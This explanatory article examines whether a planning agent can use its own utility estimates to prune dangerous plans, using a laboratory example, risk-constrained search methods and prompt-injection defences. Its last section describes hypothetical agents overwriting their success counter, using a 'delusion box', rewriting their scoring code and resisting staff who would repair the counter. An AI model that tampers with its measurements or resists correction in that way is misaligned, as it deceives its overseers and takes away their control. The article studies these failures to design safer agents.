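# Can a planning agent use its own utility estimates to prune dangerous plans during search?

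## What does it mean for an agent to search for a plan and cut off the dangerous ones?

A planning agent is a computer system that predicts the results of different plans before it acts. A plan may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold. The agent generates many plans, scores the predicted result of each, and carries out one that scores well. Its search is the process of generating, extending and comparing plans before acting. Chess programs, route finders and some designs for much more general AI systems work this way.

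No realistic agent can look at every plan, because ten possible actions at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences. So the agent builds plans piece by piece and drops the unpromising ones early. A branch is a partly built plan together with all the ways of completing it. When the agent prunes a branch, it considers none of those completions.

Programmers usually prune to save time. But some plans would wreck the agent's own hardware or falsify the measurements of its success, and since the agent already scores plans, it might use those scores to discard the dangerous ones before acting on them. This works in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurate the scores are and whether danger lowers a plan's score at all.

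### The parts of the agent

The agent needs a plan generator, which proposes plans, and a world model, which predicts what would happen if the agent carried one out. It also needs a utility function, which rates how good each outcome is by the agent's standards, and an evaluator, which estimates how well a plan or branch will do by that rating.

One participant in the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* sketches a concrete version. An action network samples actions that are likely to be good, a world-model network predicts their effects, and a value network rates the predicted situations. Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures by sampling, combines the networks, and the agent takes the action whose predicted outcomes rate highest. The value network is the evaluator in this design. It has learned an approximation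 to the utility function from training, and the agent uses only that approximation, with no separate component for the utility function itself.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is far from anything an engineer could build. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, AIXI holds a probability distribution over all computable environments and chooses actions that lead to high expected reward under that distribution. It interacts with its environment only by exchanging actions, observations and rewards, so it has no hardware inside the environment to break. Real agents lack this separation. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its own source code. Here,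 tampering means changing the hardware, sensors, memory or reward signal that measure the agent's success or keep it running.

### Expected utility and the estimate of it

A plan rarely has one certain outcome, so the agent has to score a spread of possible ones. The standard method is to weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

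$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. For a planning agent, the act is carrying out a plan. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest total.

The size of the utilities matters here, not only their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If she gives 10 to staying dry without an umbrella to carry, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. An agent that knows only that broken hardware is the worst outcome therefore does not know enough to decide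 whether to risk it.

The formula also leaves open which probabilities go in. They can be objective chances or somebody's degrees of belief, and the theory runs equally well on either. For a pruning agent these are two different numbers. The true expected utility of a plan uses the actual chances and applies the utility function correctly. The agent never has that figure. What it has is the evaluator's estimate:

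$$\widehat{EU}(A) = \sum_{o \in \hat{O}} \hat{P}_A(o)\,\hat{U}(o)$$

Each hat marks an estimate that can be wrong. The world model may give an outcome the wrong probability, the evaluator may give it the wrong value, or the list of outcomes may omit it. A trained network usually outputs a number without computing this sum term by term, but that number can be wrong for the same reasons.

### A laboratory with three plans

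Suppose an agent runs a laboratory's computers overnight. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the term performance measure for the criteria that determine how successful an agent is, and they treat when to measure as a separate question. This agent's utility is the number of simulations it has finished, measured in the morning. The designers also count destroyed hardware as −1000, because the loss goes well beyond one night's work.

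The agent has three plans to consider.

| Plan | What would happen | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the queue | 80 simulations finish | 80 |
| Raise the clock speeds | 90% chance that 95 finish; 10% chance of destroyed hardware | −14.5 |
| Overwrite the completion counter | 40 finish, while the counter shows 10,000 | 40 |

The set-up is simplified, but real agents have been given the kind of access it assumes. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers gave each AI agent its own virtual machine with persistent storage and system-level tools, then had twenty people spend two weeks trying to break the agents. Similar access to a laboratory's machines could well include the clock settings and the file that holds a counter.

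In each pass of the search, the plan generator adds a step to a partial plan, say "change the hardware settings". All the plans that begin that way form a branch. The world model predicts where the branch leads, and the evaluator scores the prediction. The agent then compares the score with a standard, perhaps a fixed minimum or the score of the best complete plan found so far. If the branch scores below the standard, the agent prunes it; otherwise the agent keeps it for another pass.

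Say the agent looks at reordering the queue first and scores it at 80. Next it takes up raising the clock speeds, and with correct estimates the sum is

$$0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times (-1000) = 85.5 - 100 = -14.5$$

so that plan goes. Overwriting the counter scores 40, because the utility function counts finished simulations and the world model correctly predicts that only 40 will finish. That plan goes too, and the agent reorders the queue.

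Which plans the agent prunes depends on what it compares them with. A floor at zero removes only overclocking. The counter plan scores well above zero, so the agent rejects it only when comparing it with something better.

The counter plan loses because its score of 40 is less than 80, not because it involves tampering. If the agent could finish 85 simulations and also overwrite the counter, that plan would win. Pruning by utility removes plans that are bad by the agent's standards, so it removes dangerous ones only to the extent that danger lowers their utility. The score of 40 also assumes that the evaluator scores the simulations and not the display. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the opposite case, in which a planner cannot tell predicted outcomes that are good from ones that only look good because something has corrupted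 the measurements.

The −14.5 also applies to only one way of raising the clock speeds. A small increase with the fans at full power might finish 84 simulations at almost no risk, and an agent that drops the whole branch because of one bad completion loses that plan too. To drop the branch safely, the agent needs an upper bound on the utility of its best completion.

### A small error in one probability

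Now keep everything about the laboratory the same and change a single number inside the agent. The hardware still has a 10% chance of burning out, but the agent's world model puts the chance at 1%. The evaluator's sum becomes

$$0.99 \times 95 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = 94.05 - 10 = 84.05$$

which beats 80. The agent raises the clock speeds, and the plan it has chosen is really worth −14.5. This is a false pass: a dangerous plan that the check lets through. The check ran exactly as designed.

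The point where the decision flips is easy to find. If the agent puts the chance of destruction at $p$, overclocking scores

$$95(1-p) - 1000p = 95 - 1095p$$

and this equals 80 when $p = 15/1095$, or about 1.4%. Above that figure the agent prunes the plan, and below it the agent carries the plan out. The check is forgiving in one way, since an agent that puts the chance at 2%, five times too low, scores overclocking at about 73 and still rejects it. But there is no gradual decline as the estimate gets worse. The agent behaves perfectly down to 1.4% and then takes a one-in-ten chance of losing the machines.

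The check can also make the opposite error, a false cut, by removing a good plan. If the true chance of damage were 0.5%, overclocking would be worth about 89.5, but an agent that put the chance at 10% would prune it and take the plan worth 80. That mistake loses about 9.5 simulations' worth of utility, compared with 94.5 for the false pass. When the possible harm is as large as −1000, some overcaution is worth the small loss, but an agent that prunes every plan it is unsure about does very little.

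If the true chance of damage had been 1%, the agent would have made no mistake by its own standards. It would have accepted destroying the hardware about one night in a hundred. The hardware's owners may disagree with that choice, but their objection would be to the value of −1000 assigned to the damage.

### Judging the search as well as the plan

So far the agent has asked only what would happen if it carried out a given plan, which is plan evaluation. It could also ask what would happen if it kept searching in a given way, which is search evaluation. The two can give different results. For example, reading the code that maintains the completion counter changes nothing in the laboratory, but the agent might predict that an hour of reading it would mostly turn up ways to inflate the counter, some of which its evaluator might wrongly score highly. It might also predict that the hour would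 use processors that could have been running simulations.

An agent that can do both can reject a plan, such as overclocking. It can also abandon a line of thought, for instance by leaving the counter code alone once it sees where reading it leads. And it can refuse to use a whole search method, such as trying every possible sequence of commands and executing whichever gets the highest predicted score.

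The tree-search agent above lacks these options, because a fixed procedure decides what to examine next and the value network rates only situations in the laboratory, not the procedure itself. Another participant in the same discussion describes an agent that chooses its next thoughts as well as its next actions. This agent can choose whether to call the planner, and it can discard the planner's answer as too unusual, too extreme or in conflict with its other goals. The participant compares this with how people plan, saying that nobody sensible pays someone to come up with a "maximally-convincing-looking plan" and then follows it. An agent that can predict and evaluate its own thinking in this way is a reflective agent. Its search evaluations are still estimates, however, and they come from the same machinery that put the risk of burnt-out hardware at 1%.

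### What a working check needs

None of this can stop a harmful plan unless the agent represents the harm. If its world model tracks the job queue and the clock speeds but has no variable for the condition of the chips, the agent will score overclocking at the full 95. More computing time will not help, because the calculation leaves out damage to the chips.

The agent must also predict the harm with roughly the right probability, which the 1% agent failed to do, and it must score the harm correctly. If the designers had never added the −1000, a destroyed machine would count as zero simulations, and overclocking would win with 85.5 even if the agent predicted the 10% risk perfectly. With a penalty of −50, overclocking would still win with 80.5. At a 10% risk, reordering the queue wins only if the penalty is worse than −55.

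Finally, all of this has to happen before the harm does. An agent that is unsure about the clock speeds might raise them for a minute to see how hot the chips get, and the chips might fail while the agent is still considering the plan. The search is also a physical process. In the comments on Joar Skalse's *Two senses of optimizer*, one reader argues that even a program built only to solve a formal problem runs on real matter and may affect its surroundings as it runs. Skalse replies that how much this matters in a given case needs careful examination. In the laboratory it matters at least a little, because the plan would burn out the same processors that are evaluating it.

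## When is it sound to cut off a branch of the search?

### Exact pruning

Pruning is sound if it never removes the best plan. Branch and bound, a standard method in optimization, guarantees this. The agent remembers the best complete plan it has found so far. For each new branch it calculates an upper bound, a number that no completion of the branch can exceed, and it prunes the branch if

$$\overline{U}(B) \le U_{\text{best}}$$

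where $\overline{U}(B)$ is the upper bound for branch $B$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ is the utility of the plan in hand.

Suppose the laboratory agent's best plan so far is to reorder the queue, which scores 80, and the next branch begins with "use only the older machines". Those machines can finish at most 50 simulations in a night, so the agent can drop the branch after one calculation, even if it has thousands of completions. If the bound were too high, say 90, the agent would only waste time exploring the branch, but a bound that is too low can make it discard the best plan.

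Alpha-beta search applies the same idea to two-player games. Suppose a chess program has found a move that secures a score of at least 3. It then considers another move and finds that the opponent has a reply that limits the program's score to 1. The opponent may have thirty more replies, but the program can ignore them, because this move is worth at most 1. As it searches, the program tracks α, the score it can already secure, and β, the score its opponent can already hold it to. A position whose value is not between α and β cannot change the choice of move. Alpha-beta skips many positions and still finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find.

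Overclocking is harder to prune. Its best outcome is 95 finished simulations and no damage, which is more than 80, so branch and bound has to keep it until the agent works out the risk. If every way of raising the clock speeds carried more than the 1.4% risk at which the decision changes, the bound would fall below 80. But the branch also contains the small increase with the fans at full power, so the agent has to split the branch and bound the parts separately.

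Exact pruning also adds no safety, because it finds a plan that scores as well as the one an exhaustive search would find with the same evaluator. The agent that puts the risk of damage at 1% will overclock with or without branch and bound. For pruning to work as a safeguard, the evaluator has to assess the harm correctly, or the agent has to estimate the harm separately and compare it with a limit.

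### Two bounds that pull in opposite directions

Suppose the laboratory forbids any plan with more than a 2% chance of destroying hardware, and the agent discards every plan whose estimated chance is above 2%. If its estimates are never too high, it will never discard a plan that is within the limit, and if they are never too low, it will never keep a plan that is over it. Estimates can meet both conditions only if they are exact.

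An agent can get around this by keeping two numbers for each plan, a lower bound and an upper bound on the risk.

| Plan | Risk is at least | Risk is at most | Decision at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large increase in clock speed | 4% | 15% | Discard |
| Small increase, fans at full power | 0% | 1% | Keep |
| Medium increase | 1% | 6% | Undecided |

For the medium increase, the agent can calculate further, ask an operator, or leave the plan out to be safe. The lower bound on a whole branch's risk must be no higher than the risk of its safest completion. The branch "Raise the clock speeds" includes the small increase, so its lower bound is close to zero and the agent cannot prune the whole branch.

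Most evaluators give only one number, and it may be wrong in either direction. A strict threshold then produces more false cuts and a loose one more false passes, so the right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. In the laboratory a false pass cost 94.5 and a false cut only about 9.5. If the agent does not know whether the risk of damage is 10% or 0.5%, and gives probability $q$ to the lower figure, then overclocking is worth

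$$89.5q - 14.5(1-q)$$

which is more than 80 only when $q$ is above about 0.91. So the agent should discard overclocking unless it is at least 91% sure that the risk is the low one.

### Cutting on a statistical forecast

Game programmers have long accepted occasional false cuts in exchange for speed. Michael Buro introduced ProbCut, the best-known method, in 1995 for his Othello program Logistello. It relies on the fact that a shallow search is a good predictor of a deep one. Before any games, the programmer runs both searches on many positions and fits a line through the results:

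$$v_{\text{deep}} = a\,v_{\text{shallow}} + b + e$$

Here $e$ is the error of the forecast, which the method treats as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. During a game the program runs the shallow search first. If the forecast lies far enough outside the window between α and β, the program skips the deep search. On the upper side, it cuts when

$$\frac{a\,v_{\text{shallow}} + b - \beta}{\sigma} \ge t$$

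With $t = 1.5$, the chance of a mistaken cut is at most about 7% if the errors are normally distributed. Logistello used the time saved to search other positions more deeply, and it played better as a result.

The laboratory agent could similarly use a quick thermal estimate as its shallow search and a detailed simulation as its deep search. Suppose the detailed scores average 5 points below the quick ones, with a standard deviation of 10. At $t = 1.5$, the agent can discard a plan against a threshold of 80 only if the forecast detailed score is at least 15 points lower. The forecast must therefore be 65 or less, which corresponds to a quick score of 70 or less.

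This is a reasonable way to save computing time but a weak way to prevent harm. When the Othello program fails to cut a bad position, it still searches that position in depth, so the mistake only wastes time. An agent that uses the quick score as its only safety check can go on to carry out a bad plan that passes. The errors are also unlikely to follow a normal distribution. The quick estimate might be within a few points of the simulation on hundreds of ordinary plans, then give overclocking a 95 because it doesn't account for how the chips fail. That error is almost 110 points, and a normal curve fitted to the errors on ordinary plans would give it almost no probability. The search increases the risk because it favours plans whose scores are too high.

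### Planning under a limit on risk

To enforce a limit on a whole plan, the agent has to know how risk builds up from step to step. Execution risk is the probability that the agent breaks a constraint at some point between now and the end of the plan. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives a formula for it that works backwards from the last step:

$$ER(s_k) = r(s_k) + \bigl(1 - r(s_k)\bigr)\sum_{s_{k+1}} T\bigl(s_k, \pi(s_k), s_{k+1}\bigr)\,ER(s_{k+1})$$

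In this formula, $r(s_k)$ is the chance of a violation in the current state, $\pi$ is the plan, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state under that plan. In the last state, the execution risk is $r$. The factor $1 - r(s_k)$ appears because later steps can add risk only if the agent has come through the current one safely. *Vulcan* (2018) has a close variant that assigns the immediate risk to an action in a state and sums over only the safe next states.

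If each hour at high clock speeds has a 5% chance of burning out the chips, the risk is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.75\%$ over two hours and about 34% over eight. An agent that checked each hour separately against a limit of 6% would approve all eight.

RAO\* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) is a planning algorithm that uses execution risk to prune. It plans for agents that cannot observe the state of the world directly and have to work with probabilities over the possible states. It looks for the plan with the best expected performance among those whose execution risk stays within a limit. It estimates the risk of each branch with a heuristic that never overestimates. If the estimate is over the limit, no completion of the branch can be acceptable, so RAO\* prunes it. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on restoring power supplies and on autonomous science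 agents.

The optimistic risk estimate keeps the search from wrongly cutting plans, but it can be far too low for the plans that remain. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3, in which RAO\* stops before it has explored one of the states. The simplest version of the heuristic gives that state a risk of zero, so the current best policy appears to have a risk of 1/4, but any deterministic policy that makes the same choice has a risk of 3/4, which is above the limit. RAO\* would correct the estimate if it ran to the end, but an agent with a deadline may have to act before then.

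Their own algorithm, RAMCP, instead keeps an upper bound that starts at 1 and lowers it only after simulations have found enough futures with acceptable outcomes. It therefore treats unexplored futures as dangerous.

Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that the best policy under a risk limit may have to choose at random. Suppose the laboratory counts only finished simulations and relies on the 2% limit to prevent damage. Overclocking finishes 85.5 simulations on average, but its risk is 10%, so the agent drops it. If the agent instead overclocked on one night in five, chosen at random, its risk would be exactly 2% and it would average 81.1 simulations, more than the 80 it finishes without overclocking. The laboratory's owners might not want to leave the risk to their machines to chance. But if they allow such mixtures, it is no longer sound to drop every branch that exceeds the limit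 by itself.

More recent planners build these limits into the tree search itself. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) presents a planner that can stop at any time and prunes dangerous actions from the tree. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for limiting the average risk or applying a hard threshold, because both become unreliable when the search has few samples. For example, if a plan fails one time in a hundred and the search samples it twenty times, there is an 82% chance that none of the samples will fail. The paper's method instead constrains the worst part of the range of outcomes, with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

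### Keeping harm separate from utility

The laboratory's designers can include the harm in the utility function as a penalty of −1000, or keep it outside as a separate 2% limit on risk. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) makes the same distinction between planners that optimize a single risk-adjusted number, as its own does, and planners that optimize one quantity under constraints on others. The choice matters when the reward is large. If overclocking could finish 300 simulations, its expected utility would be $0.9 \times 300 - 100 = 170$, and the agent would accept the 10% risk under the penalty but have to refuse it under the 2% limit.

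Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made an early case for constraints. They thought utility functions more expressive but also more expensive, because an agent looking for the best plan may in the worst case have to examine all of them. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches its goal and breaks none. Their main constraint is `dont-disturb`. If a sentence $C$ is true of something at the start, it must stay true after every action in the plan:

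$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, n$$

$W_0$ describes the world at the start, $W_j$ describes it after action $j$, and $\theta$ specifies the objects that $C$ is about. The agent does not have to repair violations that existed before it began, so it can satisfy any set of these constraints by doing nothing. Therefore, no set of them can contradict itself.

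The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. In the paper's example, a software agent has orders to free up disk space and a constraint against deleting files with no backup on tape. It considers deleting `paper.tex`, which has no backup. The planner has four ways to deal with a conflict like this:

- Disavow it, if the forbidden effect was already true at the start.
- Confront it, if the effect happens only under some condition, by making sure the condition is false.
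- Evade it, by adding a step that keeps the constraint true.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The file exists at the start and the delete action always removes it, so disavowing and confronting are impossible. The agent can copy the file to tape first or refuse to delete it. Adding the copy step lets the agent keep a branch that a simple pruning rule would have cut off.

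Each test is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects times the size of the constraint, but the effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Weld and Etzioni note that refusals sometimes speed up planning by leaving fewer branches, but can also force the planner to search much deeper or even prevent it from halting.

In the laboratory, a constraint that the completion counter must match the job log would stop the agent from overwriting the counter, even if the same plan finished 85 simulations, when comparing utilities would let the tampering through. The constraint would not stop a form of tampering that nobody had listed. Overclocking fits the method poorly because Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete information and that every action has a predictable effect, so the method cannot represent a 10% chance of damage. The designers would have to list burnt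 chips as a certain effect of raising the clock speeds or leave them out.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep the harm separate but estimate its probability. Their agent considers many theories of how the world works and gives each a probability based on the data so far. It then uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible, because the weighted average over all the theories can be far too low when the true theory has a low probability.

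Suppose the laboratory agent has three theories about its cooling system.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of damage if true |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling is good | 90% | 0.5% |
| The cooling is weak | 8% | 10% |
| A fan is failing | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is 2.45%. The agent ranks the theories by probability and treats one as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to alpha-beta search.) At α = 0.5, only good cooling remains, and the estimated risk is 0.5%, so overclocking falls within the 2% limit. At α = 0.05, weak cooling remains too, and the estimate rises to 10%. At α = 0.01, all three theories remain, and the estimate is 60%. If the cooling is in fact weak, overclocking wrongly passes at α = 0.5, and the estimate at α = 0.01 is six times the true risk.

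The paper proves that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at every time step,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

where $I^{\alpha}$ is the set of theories that the agent has kept. The proof does not require the data to be independent samples, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it observes. The condition on α is demanding, though. If the true theory started with a prior of 10% and the agent wants 95% assurance, α has to be below 0.005. The agent does not know which theory is true, so it also does not know how small α has to be. And if the true theory was never on the list, the guarantee does not apply.

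Bengio and colleagues tested this on a gambling game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable choices were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes for different settings of the check. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the check rejected few actions, and the agent often caused an explosion. At these loose settings, the check usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With α in between, the check did about as well as the plain average.

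Even a check that used the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action. If every action carried that risk, the agent would die in about 93% of full-length episodes of 25 actions, since $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$. The limit per action therefore has to be much lower than the risk the designers will accept for the whole plan.

The method can also help prevent tampering. An agent might have one theory that a signal means "harm has happened" and another that it means "the recorder has registered harm". Both theories fit the data equally well while the recorder works, so the agent keeps both if α is small enough. If tampering with the recorder is also harmful under the first theory, the agent has a reason not to tamper even the first time. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit overcaution and how to keep an agent from learning to exploit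 errors in the risk estimate.

### What hard limits cost in practice

Language-model agents read emails and web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. One defence uses rules about data rather than estimates of harm. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as sending a payment, once untrusted data has influenced the agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such rules cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

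They argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agents had to work without human approval, while the unprotected ones in effect had as much as they needed. They compared four agents on the tasks that each could finish without approvals, using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

| Agent | Tasks finished with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
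| Labels data and checks the rules | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted data from the planner (FIDES) | 50.1% |
| Also tells the planner the rules (Prudentia) | 59.1% |

FIDES and Prudentia enforce the same rules, but FIDES blocks an action that breaks them when the agent attempts it, whereas Prudentia can look for a permitted plan from the start. That gain of nine percentage points is some evidence for checking limits during the search as well as at the end. But when the agents could ask for approval, Prudentia on the newer o4-mini finished slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, 73.2% against 75.7%, and needed about half as many approvals.

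Safety rules do not always reduce performance. On WASP, a test in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and finished at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with every model Kolluri and colleagues tried. They think this is because the hidden instructions often confused the unprotected agent. However, the tasks were simple, since the agent only had to comment or upvote and could do both without reading untrusted text.

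### Why partial plans mislead

All these methods judge a branch before the agent has worked out the whole plan. One way this can go wrong is what chess programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches six moves ahead and finds that it will lose a bishop. Giving up a pawn would delay the loss until move seven, beyond the end of the search, so the bishop would appear safe. The program gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop as well.

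In the laboratory, heat might build up for three hours before the chips fail. An agent with a two-hour search horizon sees the extra simulations but not the failure. If the failure would come just before the horizon, the agent might lower the clock speeds for a few minutes, delay the failure until just after the horizon, and score the plan as safe. Searching further ahead moves the horizon but does not remove it. A more cautious agent could assume the worst about anything past the horizon, as RAMCP does with unexplored futures, but it would then reject many good plans.

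Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are harmless one at a time. Suppose the machines have a temperature alarm that shuts them down before they overheat. It is safe to turn off the alarm at normal clock speeds, or to raise the speeds while the alarm is on, but if the agent does both, the chips may burn out. An agent that checks each step against the laboratory's current state will approve both. It can detect the problem using the formula for execution risk, but only if its description of each state records whether the alarm is on. Weld and Etzioni's planner could also avoid the harm by confronting the danger and making sure the alarm stays on, provided someone has told it that high speeds are harmful when the alarm is off.

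Sometimes the agent cannot score a branch correctly without knowing what came before it. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, show this for agents that care about risk as well as average cost. In their example, an agent has to choose between a certain loss of 0.48 and an even chance of losing 0.10 or 1.00. Its utility for a total loss of $x$ is $-\sqrt{x}$, which makes it willing to gamble. The right choice depends on how much it has already lost:

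| Loss so far | Utility of the certain loss | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | Gamble |
| 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | Certain loss |

The choice ahead is identical in both rows. A planner that scored this part of the tree once and reused the score would sometimes drop the better option. It can avoid this mistake by keeping track of past losses, but it may then need many separate scores for the same part of the tree, which makes planning much slower. Koenig and Simmons point out that linear and exponential utility functions avoid the problem, because with them past losses do not affect which option is better. Real decision makers may not have such utility functions. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) discusses evidence that people's willingness to take risks changes with their wealth and past decisions.

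A limit on total risk or cost creates the same dependence on history. If the laboratory allows a total risk of 2% per night and the agent has used 1.5% by midnight, it has to reject a 1%-risk step that it could have taken at dusk. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) handles this with an algorithm that, while the agent acts, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come and compares the sum with a budget. If the budget is at risk, a policy known to be safe takes over. The agent can still explore unsafe behaviour in simulation, where each run ends when the safe policy would have taken over.

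The opposite mistake is to give up on a plan because it starts badly. Quentin Huys and colleagues found that people do this (*Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, 2012). Their participants learned to move between six states, with two moves available from each. Every move won or lost a known amount, and participants had to plan between two and eight moves to finish with as much as possible. All groups had moves that gained 140, gained 20 or lost 20, but the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

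A loss of 70 is worth taking if it leads to a gain of 140. Yet when a sequence began with a large loss, people tended to stop thinking about what came after it, even when this left them much worse off. The researchers fitted models in which a person might stop thinking ahead at any step. In the model that fitted best, stopping was more likely after a large loss than elsewhere. Simply disliking losses did not explain the pattern. The tendency was stronger in people with more symptoms of low mood, although none had a diagnosis of depression.

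An agent with the same habit would miss good plans in the laboratory. It might have to shut the machines down for an hour to replace a weak fan, losing ten simulations, before it could safely raise the clock speeds and finish 90 by morning. The plan is ten simulations behind after the first step, but that loss is not an upper bound on what the whole plan can achieve, so it is not a sound reason to prune.

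## Would the agent's own utility function count hardware tampering as bad?

The answer depends on whether the agent's utility function uses the predicted reading on the completion counter or the predicted number of finished simulations. The plan to overwrite the counter scores 10,000 by the first measure but only 40 by the second.

### Two ways to score the same prediction

A reward maximizer tries to get the highest reading it can. If $c(o)$ is what the counter shows in the morning in outcome $o$, the agent scores a plan $A$ by

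$$S_{\text{reading}}(A) = \sum_{o} \hat{P}_A(o)\,c(o)$$

A present-utility agent instead applies the utility function it has tonight, $U_{\text{now}}$, to the predicted state of the laboratory:

$$S_{\text{now}}(A) = \sum_{o} \hat{P}_A(o)\,U_{\text{now}}(o)$$

Here $U_{\text{now}}(o)$ is the number of simulations that really finish, or −1000 if the agent destroys the hardware.

Both agents consider overwriting the counter, and their world models predict the same outcome by morning. The reward maximizer compares the counter reading of 10,000 with the 80 it would get by reordering the queue, and overwrites the counter. The present-utility agent counts simulations, so it compares 40 with 80 and reorders the queue. It knows that the counter would show 10,000, and it may even predict that it would believe the false reading tomorrow. Neither fact raises the plan's score, because the agent scores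 the plan with the utility function it has tonight, which counts simulations.

The designers make two decisions that are easy to confuse. They decide whether the agent judges the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have then, and whether that function scores the state of the world or the reading on an instrument. Another plan helps separate the two. In this plan, the agent rewrites its own scoring program to return 10,000 whatever happens. Again only 40 simulations finish, but this time the counter correctly shows 40.

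| How the agent scores the future | Overwrite the counter | Rewrite the scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Future function, applied to the counter | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Future function, applied to the simulations | 40 | 10,000 |
| Present function, applied to the counter | 10,000 | 40 |
| Present function, applied to the simulations | 40 | 40 |

An agent that applies its present utility function to the counter would leave its scoring program alone but still overwrite the counter. Only an agent that applies its present function to the simulations themselves would rather reorder the queue than tamper with the program or the counter.

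One objection is that the distinction disappears in a physical machine. Some part of the hardware computes the score and another part picks the plan with the highest score, so every such machine seems bound to maximize the output of its scoring part. But the scores it compares are the ones it computes tonight, about imagined futures. A plan to alter the scoring part at 2 a.m. cannot change a score that the agent computed at midnight. The alteration would appeal only to an agent that predicts the scoring part's later output and treats that output as the goal. (A plan might still fool the scoring part as it stands, without any tampering, which is a separate problem.)

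### How the argument developed

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed instead an agent with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. Such an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function.

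Dewey also described agents that start out uncertain about what to value. As *Value learners and wireheading*, a later online discussion, explains, such an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as it acts and observes. It scores a history $h$ by the average

$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

so the rule for updating $P(U \mid h)$ becomes part of what the designers have to get right.

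Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, tested several kinds of ideal agent against a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. The reinforcement learner uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1. Suppose it puts the probability that the box exists at $P$, and could earn an average reward of $\bar{r}$ honestly. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

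$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

Their goal-seeking agent is more relevant to self-evaluation. It never changes its utility function and uses it to judge every future. But that function depends only on observations, so the agent programs the box to display success whenever that is quicker than achieving its goal. Of the four agents they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides that environment.

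Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can give itself full reward for as long as its code survives, and in a simplified case they argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is survival. They present these results as arguments, not full proofs. If the laboratory agent maximized readings, it might therefore stop working and would also have a reason to prevent the staff from repairing the counter.

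Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed moving the utility function off the observations. The agent first infers a model of its environment from what it has done and seen, then calculates utility from the state of that model:

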